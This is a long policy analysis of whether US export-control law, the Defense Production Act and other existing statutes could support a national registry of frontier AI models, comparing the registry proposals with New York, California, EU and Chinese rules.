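# Using existing export-control and sensitive-information law to oversee advanced AI models

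## What does it mean to oversee AI models with laws written for other purposes?

Export-control law, secrecy law and a few older economic statutes give the United States government some power over advanced AI models, although Congress passed them before anyone was selling such models. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) suggested using that power to start a national register of the largest models, those slightly beyond OpenAI's GPT-4. They wrote that federal laws on export controls, sensitive information and related matters "may allow initial progress toward a prudent registration ..." without new legislation.

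They gave the idea one sentence and named no statute or provision. The closest they came was to list departments that might house the registry: Commerce (which handles export controls), Energy, and Homeland Security. By 2026, Hadfield was saying that legislators still needed to enact the laws behind a registry. Testing the original suggestion therefore requires identifying the existing provisions it could rely on, then checking what each one allows an official to do and to which part of a model.

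### Learning, licensing and forbidding

The powers to learn about a model, license it and forbid it are separate, and an agency may hold one without the others. Registration lets an agency learn about a model. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a registration scheme in which developers disclose facts about their models but don't have to meet a standard or pass a test. Licensing prohibits an activity until an official approves it, and the official may refuse. Lawyers, insurers and hospitals all work under licences. A ban prohibits the activity without letting anyone apply for permission.

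In practice the powers overlap. An agency that issues licences learns a good deal from applications, but only about people who need a licence. An agency that can demand records may learn about a whole industry, but a developer can release its model before officials finish reading them. Hadfield and colleagues combined the two kinds of power by proposing both a duty to disclose and a ban on deploying or using unregistered models. A law that only lets officials ask questions would provide more of that scheme than one that only lets them block shipments, but neither would provide all of it.

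The US International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows the President to "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions, as Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) note in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. The power is narrower than this wording suggests, because the transactions must involve a foreign country or foreign national, and the President must first declare an emergency that arises at least in substantial part abroad.

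### Weights, hosted access and outputs

Different laws also apply to different parts of a model. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. Most users have only hosted access, which means that they type a prompt, the provider's computers run the model, and an answer comes back over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* likens hosted models to cloud computing because the user sees neither the weights nor the source code. The outputs are the model's answers, which can be text, computer code or something else.

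Suppose a developer in California keeps a model's weights on its own servers. An engineer in Toronto who pays for access receives the model's outputs but not its weights. A laboratory in Singapore that downloads an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, can then produce outputs without the developer's knowledge. A foreign employee of the California company may handle the weights without leaving the state.

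Export law treats the engineer in Toronto and the employee in California differently. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights fit export law most cleanly because they are an item of technology that somebody can transfer. But a control on weights alone would cover the employee and not the engineer. Lawyers still dispute whether remote use of a model, apart from anything in its answers, is an export.

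Model outputs raise a separate problem because export rules define controlled "technology" by its content. Information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item counts, whether a person or a machine wrote it. A detailed drawing of a missile guidance system is as dangerous when a chatbot produces it as when someone leaks it. The Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions to models from four leading American developers, and each model produced information that would probably fall under the parallel rules for military items in at least one category of equipment. This is fair evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence of its size, since Just Security reports that nobody manufactured anything to check the answers and that the institute has not disclosed the categories.

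A registry, by contrast, records who made a model and what it can do. It does not depend on a transfer of any kind, so it applies even if the weights never move and no foreigner ever prompts the model.

### How export control works

Export control begins when an item or knowledge passes to a foreign recipient. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls goods and technology with both civilian and military uses under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, five facts determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing a weapons project.

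Take a developer that wants to send the weights of an unpublished model to a partner abroad. The steps run roughly as follows.

1. The developer checks whether the EAR apply at all. Software and technology that are already publicly available mostly fall outside them.
2. It classifies the weights against the Commerce Control List, a catalogue that Bullock and colleagues put at more than 3,000 items. It may do this without BIS, or ask BIS for a classification.
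3. If an entry fits, the developer consults a chart that shows which destinations require a licence for that entry. If none fits, the weights go into a residual category, EAR99, and the list itself imposes no licence requirement.
4. Whatever the classification, it checks for barred recipients, forbidden uses such as weapons development, and embargoed countries.
5. If these checks turn up a licence requirement, it looks for an exception, and applies to BIS if it finds none.

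Only "a relatively small percentage" of the exports under these rules require a licence application, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information*. A company can classify its own product, conclude correctly that it needs no licence, and never send the bureau an application. This is a sensible way to control a large volume of trade, but a register compiled from the applications would miss most exports.

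"Export" has a wider meaning in export-control law than in ordinary speech. It includes sending non-public data abroad electronically. It also includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law calls a "deemed export" and treats as a shipment to that person's home country. Even a demonstration or a spoken briefing can count. But the law still requires a foreign person or destination, or at least a connection to a restricted activity such as foreign weapons work. A company that trains a model in Texas, employs only American citizens and sells access only to American citizens may have no export to classify, however capable the model is.

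The Bureau of Industry and Security warns exporters that anyone who violates one of the ten general prohibitions in the EAR faces sanctions. A registry would also need penalties, but these enforce the rules on exports. A developer cannot incur them for failing to register, because no rule requires it to do so.

### Secrecy and confidentiality

The phrase "sensitive information" in the 2023 proposal could refer to secrecy law, which restricts what people may disclose, or to confidentiality law, which restricts what the state may do with information people have disclosed to it.

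The Atomic Energy Act is the strongest American example of a secrecy law that might apply to a privately built model. It prohibits the disclosure of "Restricted Data", which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. Bullock and colleagues point out that a sufficiently advanced model might work out such data from public sources, even if its developer never meant it to. The Energy Department could then, in theory, write rules that treat models failing certain safety criteria as likely sources of Restricted Data and require their developers to apply for permits. Bullock and colleagues thought this somewhat unlikely without new legislation, partly because of free-speech objections and partly because the government might struggle to show in advance that a laboratory had reason to believe its model would be used against the United States.

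Confidentiality law restricts what officials can do with the information they receive. Hadfield compares a registry with the tax system, in which the government sees commercial details without making them all public. A registry needs confidentiality law because developers guard their training methods and data as trade secrets, and a company that expected its rivals to read its filing would have good reason to disclose little. Secrecy law would help a registry only by giving the government leverage over developers, and only over those whose models touch a forbidden subject.

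### Statutes, regulations, orders and letters

A power's legal form determines how long it lasts and whom it binds. A statute is an act of Congress, and it stands until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A regulation is a set of detailed rules that an agency makes under a statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only if a statute or the Constitution authorizes it, and a later President can revoke it.

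The last point has already mattered for AI. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Congress had not changed the law when the Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025.

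Executive orders can also keep regulations in force after their statute lapses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed the EAR mainly to carry out the Export Administration Act of 1979, which was never permanent. When that Act lapsed, Presidents kept the regulations in force through executive orders under IEEPA, according to BIS. The EAR's statutory basis is now the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

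BIS has a quicker instrument than any of these, the is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for stated transactions. The letter takes effect immediately, without a published rule. Nvidia, the chip designer, received one on 26 August 2022 covering certain chips bound for China and Russia. When BIS extended its chip controls by regulation in October 2023, it had to publish an interim rule and waive the usual 30-day waiting period, and the rule still took a few days to come into force. The Commerce Department used a letter in June 2026 to restrict two models from the AI developer Anthropic and withdrew the restriction by another letter on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

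The attraction of a letter is its speed. But BIS can only write to developers it already knows about, whereas much of a registry's value comes from bringing forward developers whom officials have not yet noticed.

### What the 2024 survey found

In a July 2024 survey, Bullock and colleagues defined "AI Oversight" as a comprehensive regime under which the US government could track and license both the hardware for making frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and the creation of those models, and license their dissemination. Their short answer was that existing law could not supply such a regime. They thought it would very probably need substantial new legislation, and that in the vast majority of cases a President should not create a licensing programme on that scale without Congress.

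Bullock and colleagues review eleven groups of laws in descending order of relevance. The Defense Production Act comes first because the Commerce Department was already using it to collect reports from developers. Export controls follow, then emergency powers such as IEEPA, conditions on federal funding, and the consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Foreign-investment review, nuclear secrecy, copyright and antitrust law rank lower. Near the bottom are the statutes against biological and chemical weapons. To use them, the government would have to argue that releasing a model amounts to knowingly helping someone make such a weapon. Bullock and colleagues found no precedent for such a suit.

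The ranking includes long shots by design. It estimates how likely officials were to use each power, but not whether that use would survive in court, because that would depend too heavily on the details. It is also partly out of date. The executive order that helped put the Defense Production Act first is no longer in force, and Congress had extended the Act itself only to September 2025.

Bullock and colleagues asked whether old laws could license everything from chips to the release of a finished model, and their "no" doesn't settle the 2023 suggestion. Hadfield and colleagues claimed only that old laws might allow a start on disclosure. That is a much smaller task, and the kind Bullock and colleagues are most hopeful about. The Defense Production Act contains a broad power to obtain information from companies, and the FTC can require confidential business information for an industry study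 without alleging any wrongdoing.

The American laws that bear most directly on the smaller claim appear below, in the survey's order and with its estimates.

| Law | Original purpose | Likelihood of use for AI oversight, as of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | To steer domestic industry towards the needs of national defence | Information power already in use; further use reasonably likely |
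| ECRA (2018) and the EAR | To keep sensitive goods, software and technology from foreign users who might turn them against US interests | Already in use; further use likely |
| IEEPA | To let the President restrict foreign transactions in an emergency | Already in use; further use possible |
| Federal Property and Administrative Services Act | To give the government an economical and efficient system for buying what it needs | Reasonably likely, through funding conditions |
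| Federal Trade Commission Act | To stop unfair or deceptive business practices | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
| Foreign-investment review law | To screen foreign investments in US businesses for security risks | Unlikely to be used directly; could help |
| Atomic Energy Act | To govern nuclear materials and keep weapons data secret | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |

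## What would a registration scheme require?

In 2023, governments knew only what companies chose to tell them about the largest AI models, and developers could only guess what safety tests their competitors were running. Other fields already address this problem through registration. Stockbrokers, companies that handle nuclear material, and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens all register with the government. Hadfield and colleagues proposed requiring the same of developers of large models.

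### The 2023 proposal

The proposed register would cover models above a threshold of size and capability. Size could be measured by the number of parameters (essentially, the model's weights) or the amount of training computation. Developers would have to describe each covered model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The office would receive only these descriptions, not the model or its data files, and would have to protect trade secrets.

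A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive answers would face substantial penalties, with de-registration as the minimum. Under the proposed ban on unregistered models, a developer that lost its registration would lose its market. The ban would apply to customers, including government bodies, as well as developers. A hospital buying a chatbot service, for instance, could ask the supplier for evidence of registration.

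Hadfield and colleagues expected most of those who registered to be harmless. They thought the register would still help investigators, because a company that went out of its way to avoid a simple filing would deserve a closer look. This works only if officials can find out who has not filed, and the proposal relies largely on customers for that.

### What the 2024 report added

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea out in detail. Hadfield was one of the four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the work. Under their example thresholds, a developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

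- its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Executive Order 14110;
- its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens, the small units, such as words or parts of words, into which developers divide data;
- it uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time when running;
- its training took at least 10^23 operations, and either its data came mainly from a high-risk field or someone has shown that it makes dangerous work in such a field easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy or improve itself.

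The thresholds were chosen to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and cover the next generation. The last threshold is a thousand times lower than the first because a small, specialised model can be dangerous without being good at anything else.

The developer would then report the following.

| Subject | What the developer would report | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact | Ownership and revenue, at first |
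| Openness | Licence terms; whether users can obtain the weights, data or source code | |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and the average number in use | |
| Training computation | Total operations including later adjustments, to within 10% | |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types such as text, images or genetic data | Source and copyright status |
| Architecture | General design, number and types of layers, major innovations | Details that would let a rival copy it |
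| Hardware | Total computing capacity; any cloud provider | Location of data centres |
| Security | Measures protecting the weights, data and source code | |
| Tests | Methods and results of any tests already done | No duty to run new tests |
| Use | Main purposes, known alternative uses, monitoring after release | |

The design gives up information about training data to win developers' cooperation. The report's summary lists the data's provenance among the things to register, but the detailed recommendation leaves it out for now. McKernon and colleagues expected laboratories to fight such a requirement because their datasets give them a commercial advantage and may expose them to lawsuits. The scheme also has no separate entry for training methods, which the 2023 proposal included. The nearest equivalents are the entries on architecture and computation.

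Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, whether through a download or a hosted service. Other industries have to notify regulators earlier. American drug companies file before clinical trials, and pesticide makers register before manufacturing begins. McKernon and colleagues prefer the later date because a developer cannot reliably describe a half-trained model, and many experimental models never reach the public. They acknowledge that a thief could take a model's weights, or its developer could lose control of it in testing, before it was registered.

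Developers would review their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought the quarterly reports BIS had just proposed would put constant pressure on laboratories without revealing much more about safety. Closely related models could share one entry as a "family". A developer would submit a complete new filing when a version exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20% in size, computation or data, or by a similar margin in a test of dangerous abilities, though reliable tests of that kind did not yet exist.

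McKernon and colleagues would enforce these requirements mainly through buyers, who would have to check that a qualifying model was registered, much as banks must verify their customers' identities. A phone manufacturer that risked a fine for building an unregistered model into its products would demand proof of registration from the developer. Developers would also face fines, set as a percentage of annual turnover. The public could see only whether a model was registered. Even a closed register would attract spies, which is one reason to collect little information about hardware. McKernon and colleagues cite a breach discovered in 2015, in which attackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office.

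### Seven requirements

These two texts yield seven requirements for testing any law that might support a register. Only some of the requirements are explicit in both texts.

1. **A duty to come forward unasked.** This is in both texts.
2. **A public threshold that also covers models used only at home.** Both texts set a threshold. Neither mentions purely domestic models, but neither exempts them.
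3. **Notice before deployment.** The 2024 report requires it. The 2023 proposal implies it by banning the deployment of unregistered models.
4. **Set content on size, training method, training data and known capabilities.** The four subjects come from the 2023 proposal. The 2024 report adds others but weakens the entries on training method and data.
5. **Confidentiality.** This is in both texts, with a public lookup added in 2024.
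6. **Penalties and a ban on using unregistered models.** Both texts have these.
7. **Continuing updates.** Only the 2024 report asks for them.

The first two requirements matter most. Without them, a law can produce useful files on particular companies, but officials could never assume that the files covered every qualifying model.

### Laws written for AI

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act comes closest to an American register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. That version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The version signed in December 2025 instead applied to developers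 that spent at least $100 million on computation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

These large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York. They must also pay a share of the administrative costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement gives the company's names and addresses and, for a privately held company, identifies everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years or when ownership changes, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

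Information about each model goes into a separate report, which the developer must publish on its website by the time it releases the model. The report covers the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as certain risks of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The report need not include the model's size, training method or training data. New York will therefore have a register of companies, with some public information about their models, whereas Hadfield and colleagues wanted a confidential register of models.

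New York goes further than the 2024 report in covering models that a company uses internally. Under the 2024 design, a developer could use a model internally for important work for years without the model appearing in the register. In New York, large developers must normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from such use. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

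The penalties are modest for companies of this size. A developer that fails to file its disclosure statement, or to correct false information in it, may owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The state's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department may add reporting requirements by regulation, so the filings could become more informative without a new statute.

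California's SB 53 uses the same computation and revenue thresholds as New York's RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' transparency reports as identical. California gives developers 15 days to submit most incident reports, which go to its Office of Emergency Services. California has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement.

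The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that threshold or the developer learns that it will. McKernon and colleagues note that technical documentation must cover the model's architecture and number of parameters. The Act has a separate register for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in education and law enforcement, but it works mainly as a contact directory.

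China announced its filing system in 2021 and expanded it in 2022 and 2023. It covers algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must report their name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. McKernon and colleagues describe its main purpose as managing AI's effect on public opinion, which explains why the filing requirement does not depend on model size.

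| Requirement | New York | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to come forward | Yes, for large developers | Partly: must publish reports, but no register | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold that includes domestic use | Yes: 10^26 operations, plus revenue for most duties | Yes: same thresholds | Yes: 10^25 operations | Partly: depends on function and social influence |
| Notice before deployment | Yes for the company; model report due by release | Model report due by release | Partly: depends on when training passes the threshold | No, under the written rule |
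| Set content | Little on size or training | Little on size or training | Largely, in documentation that regulators can request | Little: basic details and self-assessment |
| Confidentiality | Partly: model reports are public, with redactions | Partly: same approach | Yes | Partly: officials publish lists of filings |
| Penalties and ban on use | Penalties, but no ban on customers | Penalties, but no ban on customers | Fines, but no general ban on customers | Penalties, but no general ban on customers |
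| Continuing updates | Yes, for company details and risk summaries | Partly: yearly review of safety framework | Yes, for documentation | Yes, when filed details change |

Even laws designed for AI leave gaps, and none imposes the general duty on buyers that McKernon and colleagues wanted as the main means of enforcement. So an older law should not fail the comparison just because it also lacks that duty.

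Congress had enacted no comparable federal law when New York completed its Act in March 2026. In April, Wiley Rein reported that the Trump administration was promoting comprehensive federal legislation to replace the patchwork of state rules. Such a law could create a national register, or it could override New York's filing duty without replacing it, which would leave the older federal statutes as the main source of information.

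### Is computation the right trigger?

All the schemes with a numerical threshold rely at least partly on training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which works through a problem before answering and often does better when it has more computing power to do so. A threshold based on training does not count this computation. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

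Counting operations is also harder than it sounds. States could disagree about whether to include the computation a developer used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart, and companies could exploit the uncertainty to stay just below the threshold. Cheaper computing would bring more ordinary models above the threshold, while better algorithms would let more capable models stay below it. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. If it halves every eight months, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with an eighth of the computation.

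McKernon and colleagues accept that computation is a stand-in for capability until tests improve, so they add thresholds for data and active parameters and expect officials to keep revising the numbers. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a direct test of dangerous capabilities would have its own problem, because developers would have a reason not to look for a dangerous ability if finding one triggered regulation.

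An imperfect threshold does less damage in a registration scheme than in a licensing scheme. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to fill in some forms but does not need approval to release it. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, and revising the threshold every few years may not be enough to prevent that.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models, for example any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The company could report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or deploying, so lawmakers would not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one or use the awkward 20% rule for model families. This approach would also cover risks that do not come from a single model, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm.

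A company might try to avoid registration by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that few firms could plausibly claim to be at the frontier. But they admit they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller developers.

A register limited to frontier firms by a spending threshold would do little to reveal unknown developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten such firms in America, and officials can presumably name most of them already, though the register could tell the government much more about their work. A mixed trigger might do better. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as a sensible intermediate step, applying company-wide duties to anyone who has trained at least one model above a computation threshold. New York's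 law is a version of this, although its revenue test excludes smaller companies from most of the duties.

### Can registration turn into licensing?

The proposals give critics some reason to worry that registration would lead to further regulation. Hadfield and colleagues called registration a foundation for licensing where the public and policymakers wanted it, perhaps for models that help manage the power grid. McKernon and colleagues denied that their register was a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they listed licensing, restricted access to powerful models and mandatory off switches among the measures it could later support.

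A ban on unregistered models also makes registration harder to distinguish from licensing. An official who ignored a filing, or repeatedly called it incomplete, could keep a model off the market without refusing it. Critics say something like this happened in China, where a duty to file became, in practice, a requirement to get approval.

Neither proposal sets a deadline for officials to accept a filing. Making registration take effect as soon as the developer submits the required information would remove much of the danger. Officials could still de-register a developer that lied, so the law would also need to let the developer appeal to an independent body.

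## Can the government make developers report what they are building?

The federal government has required such reports once. In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing powerful AI models, or planning to. It relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Of the older American laws, this one comes closest to authorizing a register, because it does not require an export or a foreign customer.

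### Section 705

Section 705 lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as quoted in BIS's Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). He may demand reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be, in his judgement, necessary or appropriate for administering or enforcing the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support the national defence.

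BIS uses this power, which Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated to the Commerce Department and the department then delegated to BIS. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

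BIS normally uses section 705 for one-off industry surveys on topics such as staff, suppliers, finances, production and research. In November 2026, BIS and the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what slows the use of 3D printing for military equipment, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). BIS had shown little interest in AI before 2023. Bullock and colleagues report that it last assessed the American AI industry in 1994.

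### The first demands on AI developers

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, put the survey power to a new use by telling the Commerce Department to collect information, on an ongoing basis, from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to develop them. The order defined these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, have a wide range of uses, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. One such task was making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

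The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (a set of connected machines that work together) to report its location and total computing power.

The department had 90 days to begin. BIS sent its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, and Commerce announced on social media that companies had to report their safety test results. Bullock and colleagues noted that, six months later, the government had still published no further details.

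Like an is-informed letter, the survey reached only companies that officials already knew about.

### The rule BIS proposed in September 2024

On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have closed this gap by making developers come forward. A "covered U.S. person" would have had to email BIS on doing either of the following, or planning to do so within six months:

- carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
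- acquiring, developing or coming to possess a cluster with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the second threshold would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below that speed, so a training run would take longer.

The people and companies covered by the draft rule included American citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law (with their foreign branches) and any individual in the United States. The draft had no revenue test and no exemption for models that a company kept for its own use. BIS said it meant the rule for dual-use foundation models, but the draft text used only the number of operations as the trigger, so a developer could not have avoided notifying BIS by deciding that its model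 was harmless. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, using the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

Notifications would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A company that decided in March to begin a qualifying run in August would have notified BIS by 15 April, and BIS would have replied with questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any answer BIS found incomplete, and seven days to answer requests for clarification. It would have filed again each quarter while it had qualifying work, and then confirmed for seven more quarters that it had none.

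BIS's questions had to cover four subjects:

- the company's current and planned work on such models, and how it protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response;
- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security.

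The list does not mention a model's size or the content of its training data, both of which Hadfield and colleagues wanted in a register. BIS could have asked for this and other information, but a notification alone would have shown only that a run was above 10^26 operations.

Under this timetable, officials would usually have heard about a model before its training began, much earlier than under the 2024 registry design. But the rule would not have delayed a release, so a developer could have put its model on sale while BIS was still waiting for answers.

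BIS estimated that between zero and fifteen companies met the thresholds, a strangely wide range for an agency that had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. It may have kept the range wide to protect what companies had told it. It estimated the total work for new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, or roughly 330 hours each if there were fifteen.

Some supporters wanted the rule to go further. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports to give a truer picture of companies' testing and safety practices. It also proposed a confidential channel for employees and a registry of chips. The employee channel would have addressed a weakness in the draft, which left BIS dependent on each company's own account of its tests.

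### What survived the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. BIS had not adopted its proposed reporting rule by then. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024, and BIS does not appear to have completed it since. A proposed rule is not binding, so the quarterly reporting duty never took effect.

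The revocation removed the President's instruction to collect the reports, but it left in place section 705 and the 2012 order that delegates the authority under it. BIS could therefore send AI developers another survey without a new executive order, provided the Act was in force. It is unclear whether BIS has done so. BIS does not have to publish a questionnaire sent to a few companies, and the Act keeps most of the answers confidential, so outsiders might not find out.

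The Defense Production Act has become less dependable. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). But Congress missed the 30 September 2025 deadline, and the Act lapsed until November. The law that revived it set a new expiry date of 30 January 2026. The annual defence authorisation law then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026), extended it to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

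The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among the permanent parts of the Act. If BIS had adopted its quarterly rule, the rule would have lost its statutory basis for several weeks in the autumn of 2025.

A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until 30 September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also create a subcommittee to study how technologies such as AI affect the national defence. The Congressional Research Service mentions no new reporting duty for AI developers in its description of the bill. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

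The government is still willing to use the Defense Production Act. In October 2026 President Trump invoked it to support oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Officials who wanted to question AI developers again could turn to the Act, but they could not count on it being in force for more than a few months at a time.

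### Is a safety report about production?

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether a law about production could support the AI reports. One objection was that the Act exists to increase production, not to restrict it, and another was that AI did not amount to a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments legally dubious, and the text of section 705 supports that view. Having to answer questions does not stop a company from producing anything, and the section does not require an emergency. H.R. 7688 would limit the Act's power to put government contracts first to declared emergencies and disasters, but the Congressional Research Service reports no such limit on the power to collect information.

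BIS also connected safety to production. It wrote in the Federal Register notice that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need more capable models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know how many companies could supply such models and whether to support their development. It also had to know whether an enemy could disable or manipulate the models, and whether they were reliable, because an unpredictable model in a weapon could kill people. Finally, hostile states or terrorists might use such models, and the government might have to invest in defences.

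Some of BIS's questions fit this argument better than others. A list of developers and computing clusters is an ordinary inventory of an industry. Questions about the security of model weights are also easy to defend, since an army needs to know whether an enemy could tamper with its supplier's product. Asking whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a biological weapon is harder to justify, because that danger comes from the product's users and shows little about what industry can produce. BIS's reply that the answer might affect defence investment is reasonable, but the same reasoning would let it question the maker of almost any dangerous product.

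The better objection concerns how long the duty would last. Bullock and colleagues point out that earlier surveys recorded an industry's condition at one moment, whereas Executive Order 14110 asked for reports indefinitely. They also quote President George H. W. Bush, who complained in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industry data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark does not bind a court, but it shows that discomfort with the power predates the debate about AI. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains more broadly that administrations of both parties have used an ever-wider idea of national defence to subsidise industries they favour.

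No court has settled whether the government can require these reports. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the revocation left no continuing duty to challenge. A single survey like the one in January 2024 would be fairly safe legally, because it resembles what BIS has done for decades. A register would require a permanent duty on every developer above a threshold, which would be much more open to legal challenge. BIS could compromise by repeating its survey every year, but it would again be writing only to companies it had already found.

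### The Act's other powers

Title I of the Act lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies put certain government contracts first. In theory, the government could give scarce AI chips only to developers that met its conditions, which would amount to licensing the training of large models. Bullock and colleagues call this use unprecedentedly aggressive and think it unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the contracts power in the traditional way, to get more masks and ventilators made.

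Section 708 lets competitors make voluntary agreements with the President's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for carrying out those agreements. AI developers could use it to share findings about dangerous capabilities, or even to agree on a pace for larger training runs. Unlike section 705, it does not expire. But any developer could decline to join.

### Reports from cloud providers

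The government could also learn about training runs from the companies that rent out the computers. On 29 January 2024, three days after BIS sent its survey, the Commerce Department proposed a rule under IEEPA for American cloud providers. The proposal relied on the national emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

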